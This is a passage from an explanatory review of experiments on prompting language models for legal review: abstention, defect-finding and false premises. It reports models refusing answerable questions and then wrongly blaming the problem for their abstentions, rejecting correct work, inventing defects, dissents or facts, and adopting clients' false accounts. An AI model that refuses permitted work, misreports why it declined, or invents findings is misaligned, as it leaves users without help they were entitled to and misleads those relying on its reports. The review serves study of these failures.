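Zhang and colleagues describe these arguments as mostly based on real factors and treat the failure as one of following instructions. Their figures suggest that the three models that never stopped also invented more factors when no argument was possible. The factors these models wrongly attributed to a case made up 12% to 15% of all the factors supplied, compared with 3% to 8% when an argument was possible. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, and then claimed that two factors appeared in both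 cases.

The rest of the prompt may have encouraged the models to argue. It followed the order to stop with detailed instructions for all three steps and a full worked example of an argument, but gave no example of stopping. The researchers didn't test other wordings or a prompt without the order, so the experiment can't show how much the order helped. They also don't report how often the models stopped on the 60 sets that did support an argument. The models date from May 2025 or earlier, and the experiment gave them tidy lists of factors, which real cases don't provide.

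### When the correct holding is missing

Demir's October 2026 test uses newer models and measures both kinds of error. It is based on CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions that cite a case and briefly state its holding in parentheses. CaseHOLD removes that statement and offers five holdings to choose from. Demir added a sixth option, "none", and in almost a third of the passages replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

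In one passage, the court says it is not its place to introduce a remedy that looks better for the appellant in hindsight. Under the replacement holding, a remedy pursued too late is no different from a claim raised too late. This holding sounds relevant, and all six ordinary language models in the test chose it.

Demir compared these six models with four decision models, a type that TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 with Jev. Developers build decision models from language models, but a decision model writes no text. It receives a passage and a closed list of options, and returns a probability for each. TypeSafe trains Jev to give probabilities that match how often its answers are correct, not on people's preferences. Users can set their own threshold, for instance by sending a passage to a lawyer whenever the probability of "none" is above 20%.

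The table gives the two error rates for each model. The d′ values, calculated from those rates, measure how well the model distinguished passages with a correct holding from passages without one. The last column comes from a side test on 406 passages, in which the models saw only the citation and had to pick the holding. Guessing would get 20% right.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a holding was correct | d′ | Right from the citation alone |
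|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 37.8% | 4.2% | 2.04 | 74.4% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% | 1.93 | 71.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41.0% | 9.5% | 1.54 | 63.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 67.1% | 2.8% | 1.47 | 53.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Language model | 61.6% | 7.0% | 1.18 | 46.6% |
| Jev | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% | 1.16 | 45.3% |
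| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 81.1% | 2.6% | 1.06 | 50.0% |
| Mistral Small | Language model | 65.1% | 7.7% | 1.04 | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision model | 60.8% | 9.5% | 1.04 | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.97 | 34.7% |

Jev picked a wrong holding least often, but it also chose "none" on about one in four passages that had a correct holding. GLM 5.3 Flash picked a wrong holding twice as often as Jev but has almost the same d′, so the two models differ mostly in their threshold for choosing "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash was much better than either at recognizing when the correct holding was missing.

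The models that knew more case law were generally better at judging whether the correct holding was on the list, as the last two columns show. A model that remembers a case's real holding can easily tell when it isn't listed. Alternatively, more capable models may simply be better at both tasks. Demir found that replacing the names and citations with fictitious ones lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, which suggests that the models don't depend on recognizing cases. But that check used only passages where the correct holding was listed, so a model might still do worse at noticing a missing holding when the cited decision is too recent or obscure for it to know.

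The "none" option clearly helped. Replies had to be one of the listed options, so without "none" every reply on the 1,670 altered passages would have been wrong. With it, the language models were wrong on 38% to 86% of those passages, and they needlessly chose "none" on 2% to 8% of the unaltered ones. Different wording might reduce the errors further. The question in the prompt was "Which holding statement is the one the citing court gave for that case?", which presupposes that one of the listed holdings is correct, and only the last option, "none", indicated otherwise. Demir used a single wording, so the study can't show whether a question such as "Does any of these holdings fit?" would have led to fewer wrong picks.

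The results may also understate what the best models can do. All six language models were cheap versions, and the most expensive cost 66 cents per 1,000 questions. They ran at their lowest reasoning setting other than none, except for GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting, and they could not explain an answer before giving it. Demir also points out that authority can be missing in other ways, such as when a later court has overruled the case or the case comes from the wrong jurisdiction.

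### Confidence figures and a second opinion

Before the main study, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to answer 1,000 of the questions and rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. It picked a holding in 60% of the passages where none was correct, with an average confidence of 91% in those picks. Treating every answer below 90% confidence as an abstention considerably reduced the wrong picks, but finding a threshold that works requires questions with known answers.

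A second model can check an answer without relying on the first model's confidence. In Demir's version, the system accepts an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if pplx-decider, a decision model from Perplexity, chooses the same option. If the two disagree, a person reviews the passage. The table shows the results on 3,720 passages.

| | Gemini alone | Gemini with the agreement check |
|---|---|---|
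| Correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Needless review | 3.0% | 12.7% |

The check halves the wrong citations, adds about 1% to the cost of running Gemini and quadruples the needless reviews. It is worthwhile under Demir's formula for weighing the errors if a wrong citation is at least 1.1 times as bad as a needless review. Most lawyers would probably put the ratio far higher, since a wrong citation can lead to court sanctions. However, the 12.7% understates a lawyer's workload because it covers only passages where a correct holding was available. The lawyer would also have to deal with the passages where the system rightly accepted no holding.

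Gemini and pplx-decider agreed on a wrong holding in 9.4% of the passages, so a reader who saw only that they agreed might trust the answer too much. A firm that weighs wrong citations more heavily can choose a stricter rule. With a ten-to-one weighting, the best rule for most pairs of models cut wrong citations to about 2% or less but sent more than half of the passages to a person.

### When the option itself causes abstention

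Giving a model the option to decline can also make it abstain on questions it could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with a set of premises and a conclusion that was either true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third choice, the models picked it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, with its accuracy falling from 61.9% to 23.2% on the harder of the two problem sets.

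When the third choice was an arbitrary word such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular" instead of "Unknown", the models picked it almost as often. One model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers the abstentions, and that the models may have learned to imitate abstention instead of expressing real doubt.

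Their follow-up test suggests that much of the models' uncertainty was real. With the "Unknown" option removed from the problems they had abstained on, the models answered about 66% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model that knew the answers to about a third of these problems and guessed the rest would get about the same score, so perhaps only a third of the abstentions were needless. The models also picked "Unknown" much more often on other problems where the premises did leave the conclusion open.

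The models gave misleading reasons for abstaining. When the researchers asked whether the fault lay with the model or the problem, the models chose the problem at least 94.6% of the time, although all of these problems had answers. In contract review, a similar model might report that the agreement leaves a point unsettled when the model has only failed to work it out. Before accepting such a reply, a reader can ask which clauses conflict or what information is missing.

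Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions, including medical exam questions, lowered accuracy by at most 4.2 points. Relabeling the answers to the logic problems A, B and C did not remove the effect, so the cause is probably the kind of question and not its layout. In Demir's task, language models also choose from a list, and they seldom chose "none" needlessly. A question like "Does this lease allow subletting?" is closer to the logic problems, because the lease may allow it, forbid it or say nothing about it. Permission to decline might therefore cause more needless abstention when models read contracts than when they match holdings to citations. This is an inference, since Ling and colleagues used no legal texts. They found that needless abstention fell with size among the instruction-trained versions of Google's Gemma 4, so larger models may be less prone to it.

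### Reasoning models

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out a long analysis before they answer, were worse at declining unanswerable questions. Their benchmark has over 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, including questions with missing facts, false premises and no known answer. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models from which they were developed. They often made up the missing facts, and they sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their analysis. Letting them reason for longer generally reduced abstention further, although it raised accuracy on answerable questions.

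A carefully written system prompt made the models abstain more often, but Kirichenko and colleagues don't think it fixes the underlying weakness. None of the 20 datasets is about law, and the models are now well out of date.

The same weakness did not appear in the trade secret test, which explicitly ordered models to stop. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, one of the two reasoning models in *AbstentionBench*, stopped 7 times out of 30, while Llama 3 70B, a close relative without the reasoning training, stopped once. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, came second of the eight models. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, but if reasoning training makes models less likely to abstain, an explicit order may partly offset that effect.

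Letting models decline to answer had a weaker effect in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). The paper used 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions and counted how often a model reasoned its way to contradictory answers within a pair. When the prompt allowed "N/A" for unclear cases, most of the five models contradicted themselves slightly less often, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so slightly more often.

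### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to abstain at the right times, so that less depends on the prompt. Demir tried this with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba that is small enough for a law firm to run without sending client files elsewhere. Demir trained one copy on Jev's probabilities and another on the correct answers, using 10,000 passages for each. The table compares both copies with the original model on the CaseHOLD test.

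| Version of Qwen3-8B | Picked a holding when none was correct | Chose "none" when a holding was correct | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.57 | 43.6% |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 31.2% | 24.6% | 1.18 | 63.8% |
| Trained on correct answers | 38.1% | 7.2% | 1.76 | 74.9% |

Before training, the model had a lower wrong-pick rate than any of the ten models in the main comparison, but only because it chose "none" for most passages. Ranking the three versions by wrong-pick rate alone would put them in exactly the wrong order.

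In general-domain experiments, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained only on examples of abstaining abstained far too often, and that those trained only on examples of answering answered far too often. Training on a moderate mixture of the two generally worked much better. The trained models also followed other instructions about as well as before.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) worked on the reward model, a second model that scores replies during preference training. If ordinary preference training teaches models that abstaining is unhelpful, a reward model that scores appropriate abstentions highly could correct this. The researchers started from 100 expert questions about the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, and the official guidance that answers them. They gave four language models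 each question with ten passages, which only sometimes included the one with the answer. They then paired the replies and recorded which reply in each pair was better.

If the passages contained the answer, an attempt to answer ranked above an abstention, and the researchers compared attempts by how well the passages supported them, then by correctness and completeness. If the passages did not contain the answer, an abstention ranked above any attempt. For example, if the passages do not give the sentence a court imposed, "The provided context is insufficient to answer this question" ranks above "five years imprisonment". A language model graded the replies, and three others, grading independently, mostly agreed with it.

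Training on such pairs improved the reward models' choices by up to 25.6 percentage points. Models trained mainly on Victorian criminal law also improved by 16.2 points on questions about American housing statutes, so part of what they learned carried over to another legal system. Most models initially preferred the shorter of two replies, and the researchers got much better results after balancing reply lengths in the training data.

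These scores measure how often a reward model prefers the better of two finished replies, not how often a model trained with it would correctly abstain on a lawyer's question. The ranking rule could also make such a model too cautious, because it ranks an abstention above even a correct answer from memory when the passage with the answer is missing. The model might then decline to state a well-known rule of law because a search failed to return the right page.

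## Experiments that ask the model to find problems in a document

Four studies asked language models to look for contradictions, risky clauses or legal issues in privacy policies, police rules, contracts and everyday requests for advice. They show how often models report problems that aren't there, and some also varied parts of the prompt, such as definitions and examples. Their main gap is that none gave a model the same documents with and without permission to report no problems. That would be the most direct test of whether this permission prevents invented defects. A study of computer code is a useful comparison, because running a program can settle whether it works.

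### Asking for contradictions

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find contradictions in the privacy policies of ten popular Android apps, including TikTok and WhatsApp. A policy contradicts itself if, for example, it says the company collects no personal information and later says the company collects email addresses.

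The researchers wrote two prompts. The simple one named the task and the reply format but did not define a contradiction. The detailed one defined two kinds. In the first, the policy denies a practice for a broad category of data but admits it for a specific item in that category. In the second, the policy admits the practice for the category but denies it for an item. The detailed prompt included the instruction to "extract all contradictions", which is a fault-finding request. A model could enter zero in the reply's field for the number found, but the researchers did not state that zero was an acceptable answer.

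Two of the researchers checked every reported contradiction. They initially agreed on about 90%, discussed the rest, and counted any borderline case as false.

| Model | Prompt | Reported | Correct | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Simple | 44 | 4 | 40 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Detailed | 19 | 5 | 14 | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Simple | 35 | 6 | 29 | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Detailed | 28 | 7 | 21 | 25.0% |

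Of the 126 contradictions in the table, 104 were false. (The paper's text gives the total as 120, but the counts for the four runs add up to 126.) In one false finding, a model with the simple prompt reported a contradiction because WhatsApp's policy names an Irish company as the provider for European users and elsewhere tells users to send privacy questions to an American one.

The models seldom made up the text they cited. Aryal and colleagues compared 1,504 quoted sentences with the policies, and at least 92% of those from each combination of model and prompt matched closely. Among the quotations that did not, the ones they inspected were shortened or merged sentences. The models instead invented conflicts between pairs of real sentences, an error that checking the quotations would not reveal.

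Aryal and colleagues conclude that without a precise definition, models report superficial differences as contradictions. The table fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it. GPT-5.2 made only four correct findings with one prompt and five with the other. An exact test on those counts gives p = 0.11, so the difference in precision could be due to chance.

A second run, with the standing instructions moved into a system prompt, weakens the conclusion further. GPT-5.2's precision was 19.6% with the simple prompt and 20.8% with the detailed one, and Gemini's was 23.1% and 25.0%. The detailed prompt still cut the contradictions GPT-5.2 reported from 51 to 24, but the correct ones fell from 10 to 5. In this run, the definition made GPT-5.2 report fewer contradictions without making its reports noticeably more reliable.

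When the researchers added one worked example to the detailed prompt, however, GPT-5.2 reported 43 contradictions instead of 19. Ten of the 43 were correct, a precision of 23.3%. A user who saw only the number of findings might conclude that one prompt had been run on a much worse policy than the other, although the policies were the same.

The study doesn't provide enough information to calculate a false-finding rate, because nobody listed the passages without a contradiction. Recall is also unknown, because nobody knows how many contradictions the policies contain, but the models clearly missed some. The four runs in the table found 18 different real contradictions in total, and no single run found more than seven.

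The same models did much better with a checklist. Their precision ranged from 74% to 89% when the researchers asked whether each policy met the disclosure requirements in Article 13 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Each checklist item can be answered yes or no, whereas a request for all contradictions doesn't indicate when to stop. The form of the question may explain part of the gap, but finding a listed item is also easier than comparing every sentence with every other.

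Definitions did not help on every task, either. In another task, the models had to find terms that a policy used or classified differently from California's privacy statute. Gemini's precision fell from 76.6% with the simple prompt to 61.9% with the detailed one, which included the statute's categories. GPT-5.2's precision stayed at about 53%.

### Allowing an empty answer

In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models whole commercial contracts with questions about 41 types of clause, such as a cap on liability or a ban on competing. The prompt told the model to act as a junior legal assistant and either copy out the relevant sentences or reply "no related clause". In 70% of the 4,128 items, the contract didn't contain the type of clause in question. The researchers didn't test a prompt without the "no related clause" option.

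The paper doesn't report how often models produced a clause where there was none, but the rate can be calculated from its F1 and F2 scores. Both combine precision and recall, and F2 gives recall more weight. If a is the number of false findings per correct one and b is the number of misses per correct one, then F1 = 2/(2 + a + b) and F2 = 5/(5 + a + 4b).

GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.641 and an F2 of 0.672, which works out to about 0.68 false extractions and 0.44 missed clauses for each correct extraction. About 1,238 items had a clause, and the model extracted roughly 860 of them correctly. It also reported a clause in about 585 (20%) of the 2,890 items without one. These estimates assume that the researchers computed both scores from the pooled items instead of averaging them over clause types.

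The table shows the results of applying the same method to five of the models. Calculating d′, which measures discrimination, also requires assuming that the reported rate of wrong "no related clause" answers is a share of the items that had a clause.

| Model | Said "no related clause" when there was one | Reported a clause when there was none (calculated) | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 85% | not finite |
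| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 49% | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 32% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 20% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 6% | 2.2 |

Four of the models have almost the same d′, but their false-finding rates range from 6% to 49%, so they differ mostly in their threshold for reporting a clause. All of them had the same permission to report nothing, so the wording doesn't set the threshold by itself. A law firm therefore can't assume that a prompt that works well with one model will work well with another.

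*ContractEval* calls wrong "no related clause" answers a sign of "laziness" and describes Gemma's rate of zero as impressive. Gemma would rank first on a test that penalized only missed clauses, but if the calculation is right, it avoided that error only by producing a clause for nearly every question.

Some of the questions in the benchmark also assume that the clause exists. For example, "What is the renewal term after the initial term expires?" implies that the contract renews. Others leave this open, such as "Does the contract contain a license granted by one party to its counterparty?" Comparing false findings between the two forms would be an easy way to test whether the assumption affects them, but a fair test would have to use both forms on the same contracts and clause types.

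A prompt can also allow a model to return nothing while encouraging it to include doubtful findings. Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, describe a system that an American police department is piloting to find rules that officers can't follow together. One rule might require two hours of refresher training a year and another four. Claude Haiku, a cheap model, first compares each section of one policy with a numbered list of requirements from another. Its prompt allows it to return an empty list but also includes the instruction "when in doubt, INCLUDE it". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then examines each candidate conflict and can reject it.

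The researchers gave the system 302 pairs of real rules, 26 of which conflicted. It reported 57 conflicts, of which 23 were correct and 34 were false. It therefore found 88.5% of the real conflicts (recall), but only 40.4% of its reports were correct (precision), and it reported a false conflict in 12.3% of the 276 pairs without one. Baker and colleagues estimate that precision would fall to about 6% if conflicts were ten times rarer, because false findings far outnumber real ones when defects are rare.

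The researchers accept false conflicts because a reviewer can quickly dismiss them but never sees a conflict the system missed. When the system had to find the pairs of requirements itself, it still found only 16 of the 26 conflicts, and the researchers warn that a report with no conflicts doesn't mean the rules are consistent. Changing how many requirements the first model saw at once and changing the second model's instructions together raised recall for all related pairs from 35.4% to 47.2%, but also raised the number of unrelated pairs that the system wrongly linked from 12 to 20 of 175.

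Baker and colleagues also replaced the second model but kept its prompt. The results again show how differently models can respond to the same wording.

| Second model | Conflicts found | Unrelated pairs correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.5% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.6% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.3% | 82.3% |

Opus 4.8 is generally a stronger model, yet it found fewer than half of the conflicts. The researchers had tuned the prompt for Sonnet 4.5 on these same 302 pairs, which favors that model. They didn't test removing the permission to return nothing or the instruction to include doubtful cases, so the test can't show what effect each had.

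Examples without problems may help too, but the evidence is anecdotal. Hannah, Sousa and colleagues (2024), in *A Prompt Engineering Approach and a Knowledge Graph based Framework*, wanted models to warn people when everyday advice, such as a recipe for homemade gin, could get them into legal trouble. When they asked ChatGPT-4 for a jam recipe and any potential legal issues, it listed rules about selling homemade jam. Such rules may well exist, but the user hadn't mentioned selling jam, so the model had to assume a plan to sell in order to have something to report.

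Hannah and colleagues say that models tend to overstate legal issues unless the prompt includes sample answers both with and without them. Their template has a sample question about building a card tower, with an answer that lists no legal issues. But they also instruct the model to list none if a question "is completely safe legally". They give no counts and didn't test the samples and the instruction separately, so either could explain any improvement.

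The published results with the template are mixed, with both irrelevant warnings and missed ones. Three older models correctly listed no legal issues when asked how to improve at football. When asked for a packing list for wild camping, Llama 2 and Gemini appropriately warned that camping may be prohibited in some places. Llama 2 also warned about hunting and fishing without a license, although the user had mentioned neither activity. ChatGPT-3.5 gave no warning.

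### Asking for explanations and fixes

Many users ask a model to explain each problem and suggest a correction because they assume this makes the model more careful. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this assumption on more than 700 short programming tasks. Each task had one program that met the written requirement and one with a known fault. Five models judged from the text alone whether each program met the requirement.

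One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for a short explanation. The fullest prompt asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives each model's false-finding rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks. This rate is the share of correct programs that the model rejected.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
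|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

With the shortest prompt, which asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o wrongly accepted four faulty programs and wrongly rejected 43 good ones. With the fullest prompt, which also asked for an explanation and a fix, it accepted no faulty programs but rejected 120 good ones. The fullest prompt made GPT-4o more likely to find fault and, if anything, slightly worse at telling good programs from faulty ones. Its d′, which measures that ability, fell from 2.6 to 2.1. Both values include the usual correction for a model that misses nothing, which adds half an item to each count.

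The size of the effect varied a lot between models, but all of them were biased toward rejection. Every model rejected at least 22.5% of the correct programs in every test set, whichever prompt the researchers used. Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct HumanEval programs when asked for an explanation, then more when also asked for a fix. When asked for an explanation, Mistral also accepted more of the faulty programs, 14.6% instead of 6.7%.

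The order of the steps suggests why asking for a fix raises wrongful rejections. The fullest prompt asks for the verdict first, so a model that follows it decides before writing any explanation, and the written reasoning can't have changed the verdict. But the model has already read the request for a corrected program, and it has an explanation and a correction to write only if it answers "no". Asking for a fix may therefore work like asking the model to find faults. Jin and Chen similarly suggest that detailed prompts push models toward excessive fault finding.

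All three prompts asked neutrally whether the code met the requirement and allowed the answer "yes", but this didn't prevent the false findings. On MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 87.9% with the fullest prompt. Although no one in these studies tested this on contracts, a lawyer who writes "say if the clause is fine" and then asks for a redraft of every defective clause might partly undo the permission in the same way.

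Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct programs, and found that they mostly concerned substance rather than style. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example that would prove it. In another 14.1%, the model faulted the program for failing a requirement that the task didn't contain. It claimed an error at the edge of a range in 13.2% and misread the requirement in 11.7%. The closest legal equivalent of adding a requirement would be criticizing a lease for lacking a clause that neither the law nor the client calls for.

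Tests on legal and policy texts give only limited support to the idea that more reasoning produces more false findings. In one version of the police system, Baker and colleagues made the model reason through a set procedure before choosing a label. Precision for conflicts fell from 44.4% to 30.4%, because the model applied the procedure inconsistently to rules with nearly the same wording. Since the reasoning came before the label, the cause is probably different from the one in the code experiment.

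In *ContractEval*, turning on Qwen3 8B's reasoning mode reduced its wrong "no related clause" answers from 24.8% to 11.0%, but its false-finding rate, calculated as before, rose from 6% to 14%. Its d′ hardly changed, so reasoning mainly made the model more likely to report a clause, whether or not one existed. For the smaller Qwen3 4B, reasoning lowered the false-finding rate from about 13% to 9%.

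Asking for reasons might still help if the model has to meet a specific test. One of the police system's prompts requires the model, before reporting a conflict, to name a situation in which the same officer can't comply with both rules. If it can't, it must choose another label. A prompt for contract review could similarly ask the model to name the event that would cause the client a loss. This is more demanding than asking why a clause is defective, but Baker and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the requirement in the police prompt.

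### When experts disagree about the defect

In code review, a test can often show whether a criticism is right. Jin and Chen propose a filter that runs both the original program and the model's corrected version through the same tests. If the original passes, that is good reason to discard the criticism. Contracts have no such test, because whether a term is defective can depend on what the parties meant, what a court would decide and how much risk the client will accept.

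Lawyers could dispute one of the findings in the privacy study. TikTok's policy says the company does not sell personal information or share it with third parties for "cross-context behavioral advertising". It also says the company shares information with service providers and business partners for purposes that include advertising. Gemini reported a contradiction with both prompts. Aryal and colleagues counted this finding as correct, reasoning that advertising in general might include the behavioral kind.

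A privacy lawyer could answer that the two statements are compatible. The California Consumer Privacy Act distinguishes cross-context behavioral advertising, which targets people based on their activity across different companies' sites and apps, from other advertising services that a company buys from a service provider. TikTok could therefore do one without the other. But "business partners" is vague and could include the third parties in the first statement.

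The researchers had said they would count borderline cases as false, and they report no dispute over this one. If they had counted it as false, Gemini's precision would have been 14.3% instead of 17.1% with the simple prompt, and 21.4% instead of 25.0% with the detailed one.

The definitions in the prompts are also open to dispute. Under the detailed privacy prompt, the model looks for cases where a company says it collects a broad category of data but not a particular item within it. This is often just an exception, since a company can collect personal information without collecting fingerprints.

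The police prompts have a similar difficulty. In one sample conflict, one rule requires officers to report a use of force within four hours and another gives them twenty-four. Baker and colleagues define a conflict as two requirements that an officer can't both satisfy, but an officer who reports after three hours satisfies both of these. In another prompt, they ask whether obeying one rule could breach the other. By that test the rules conflict, because an officer who reports after twenty hours meets the longer deadline and misses the shorter one. A department would probably want to know about the mismatch either way, but researchers would record the finding as false under the stricter definition and correct under the other.

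The answer keys also differ in quality. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training, supervised by experienced lawyers, labeled the contracts used in *ContractEval*. For the police rules, one language model proposed the labels, another challenged them, and people checked only the disputed pairs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these are not expert labels and that they don't know how often human labelers would agree. The labels may therefore be wrong for some of the 34 conflicts counted as false and some of the 23 counted as correct.

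Disagreement among lawyers affects both the number and the kind of errors a model is judged to make. If competent lawyers are split on whether TikTok's statements conflict, a model that reports a definite contradiction is overconfident, but it hasn't invented the finding. A simple count of correct and false findings doesn't distinguish these two kinds of error.

The code results may not carry over to contract review for other reasons too. Jin and Chen used equal numbers of correct and faulty programs, most of them very short, and asked for one verdict on each. A contract reviewer usually works through a long document with few defects and can report any number of findings. GPT-4o, which showed the largest rise in wrongful rejections among the commercial models, is also several generations old. Asking for explanations and redrafts probably changes how readily a model criticizes a contract,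 but the size of the effect, and even its direction in a current model, is unknown.

An experiment on contracts could have several lawyers label each clause independently, to account for disagreement about which clauses are defective. The researchers could then compare prompts on the clauses that all the lawyers considered sound, where a reported defect is most likely to be invented. They could also check whether the model expresses appropriate doubt about the disputed clauses.

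## Experiments that ask the model to help, take a side or accept a premise

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for responses to several quite different kinds of prompt. The table shows four things a prompt can add to a question. The examples refer to the fictitious contract in the first section, which either party may end by giving 30 days' notice by email.

| Addition to the prompt | Example |
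|---|---|
| A general instruction to be helpful | "Be as helpful as you can." |
| A client or a role | "You are the lawyer of a client who wants to leave tomorrow without paying." |
| A false premise | "Why is the notice clause void?" |
| A misleading authority | A copy of a statute, altered so that it forbids notice by email |

The right response depends on what was added to the prompt. A model should reject a false premise, but it may properly work for a client. It usually can't detect a well-made alteration in a statute unless it knows the real text or can look it up. Evidence about one of these additions is therefore weak evidence about the others.

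### False premises

ChatGPT once invented a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, although she had joined the majority. *Large Legal Fictions* tested for this kind of error systematically in GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. In one task, the researchers named a real case and judge and asked about a dissent the judge had not written. In the other, they asked when the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it had never overruled. They used 1,000 cases for each task and level of court, and counted any reply that did not supply the requested information as correct.

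The last column of the table comes from a separate task, in which the researchers asked for the year of 279 real overrulings.

| Model | Described a nonexistent dissent (Supreme Court) | Described a nonexistent dissent (appeals courts) | Dated an overruling that never happened | Wrong about the year of a real overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 84.2% | 53.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33.8% | 40.8% | 82.1% | 91.9% |
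| PaLM 2 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 97.2% |

Llama 2 seems to have rejected premises readily without being able to tell true ones from false ones. It scored highest of the models on false premises, but when the premise was true, it was wrong 97% of the time. Its score on false premises also included many replies that falsely denied that the case or the judge existed, which the researchers counted as correct.

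GPT-4 accepted fewer false claims that a case had been overruled than GPT-3.5 did, but about twice as many false claims that a judge had dissented. A model's resistance to one kind of false premise therefore doesn't predict its resistance to another.

The experiment can't show how much of the error came from the premise, because the researchers didn't ask about the same cases neutrally ("Did this judge dissent?"). A model that knows nothing about a case might give a wrong answer with either wording. The models tested are also long out of date.

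A model that always challenged the premise would have drawbacks too. *Large Legal Fictions* points out that if a prompt contains a false statement, an answer can't be faithful to both the prompt and the law. The paper suggests that people without a lawyer may need the model to put the law first, while experienced lawyers may prefer it to follow the prompt. For instance, a lawyer may want to know what would follow if a clause were void, without believing that it is.

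A multiple-choice question also has a false premise if the right answer is missing, as in Demir's test. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, gave two models three sets of legal exam questions, then replaced each correct answer with "None of the provided options is correct". Average accuracy fell from 87.3% to 51.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77.6% to 46.4% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On medical questions, it fell by 29 and 19 percentage points, respectively.

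This comparison is better controlled because the questions are otherwise identical. But some of the drop may occur because the task is harder, since a model must now rule out three wrong answers instead of recognizing a right one.

### A client's account

A client's account can mix many false premises with true statements. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such accounts in simulated consultations based on 461 Chinese and American court cases. Legal experts wrote the facts of each case twice, once as the party believed them and once as the court found them. The two versions conflict on 3,800 of the 5,532 facts.

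In each consultation, one language model plays the client and answers from the party's version of the facts. The model under test plays the lawyer, who can question the client for up to ten turns and then writes a memo analyzing the case. A panel of language models grades the memo and the conversation against both versions.

Three of the scores, each from 0 to 1, help to show whether the model adopted the client's account or invented support for it. Fact Coverage measures how many of the facts the model picked up. Fact Resolution measures how many it handled correctly in the memo, for instance by noting that a claim lacked evidence. Fidelity measures whether the consultation supports the memo's claims.

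High coverage with low resolution suggests that the model accepted the client's story without testing it. In that case, high fidelity means the model mostly kept to what the client said, while low fidelity means it added claims of its own. The table shows five of the 26 models.

| Model | Fact Coverage | Fact Resolution | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.583 | 0.934 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.531 | 0.873 |
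| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.710 | 0.420 | 0.898 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.805 | 0.441 | 0.741 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 0.530 | 0.224 | 0.619 |

DeepSeek's and Grok's models resolved a similar share of the facts, but Grok's made many more claims that the consultation did not support. A reader who checked the memos only against the client's statements would catch more of Grok's errors than DeepSeek's.

In one consultation, about a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.95 for coverage and a perfect 1.0 for fidelity, but only 0.1 for resolution. The client believed the employer had underpaid wages, and the model built its analysis on that theory. It did not first check whether the bonus had any basis in a contract or company policy, or whether the entry on the pay slip was a promise to pay. The conversation supported every claim in the memo, but the analysis took the wrong legal route.

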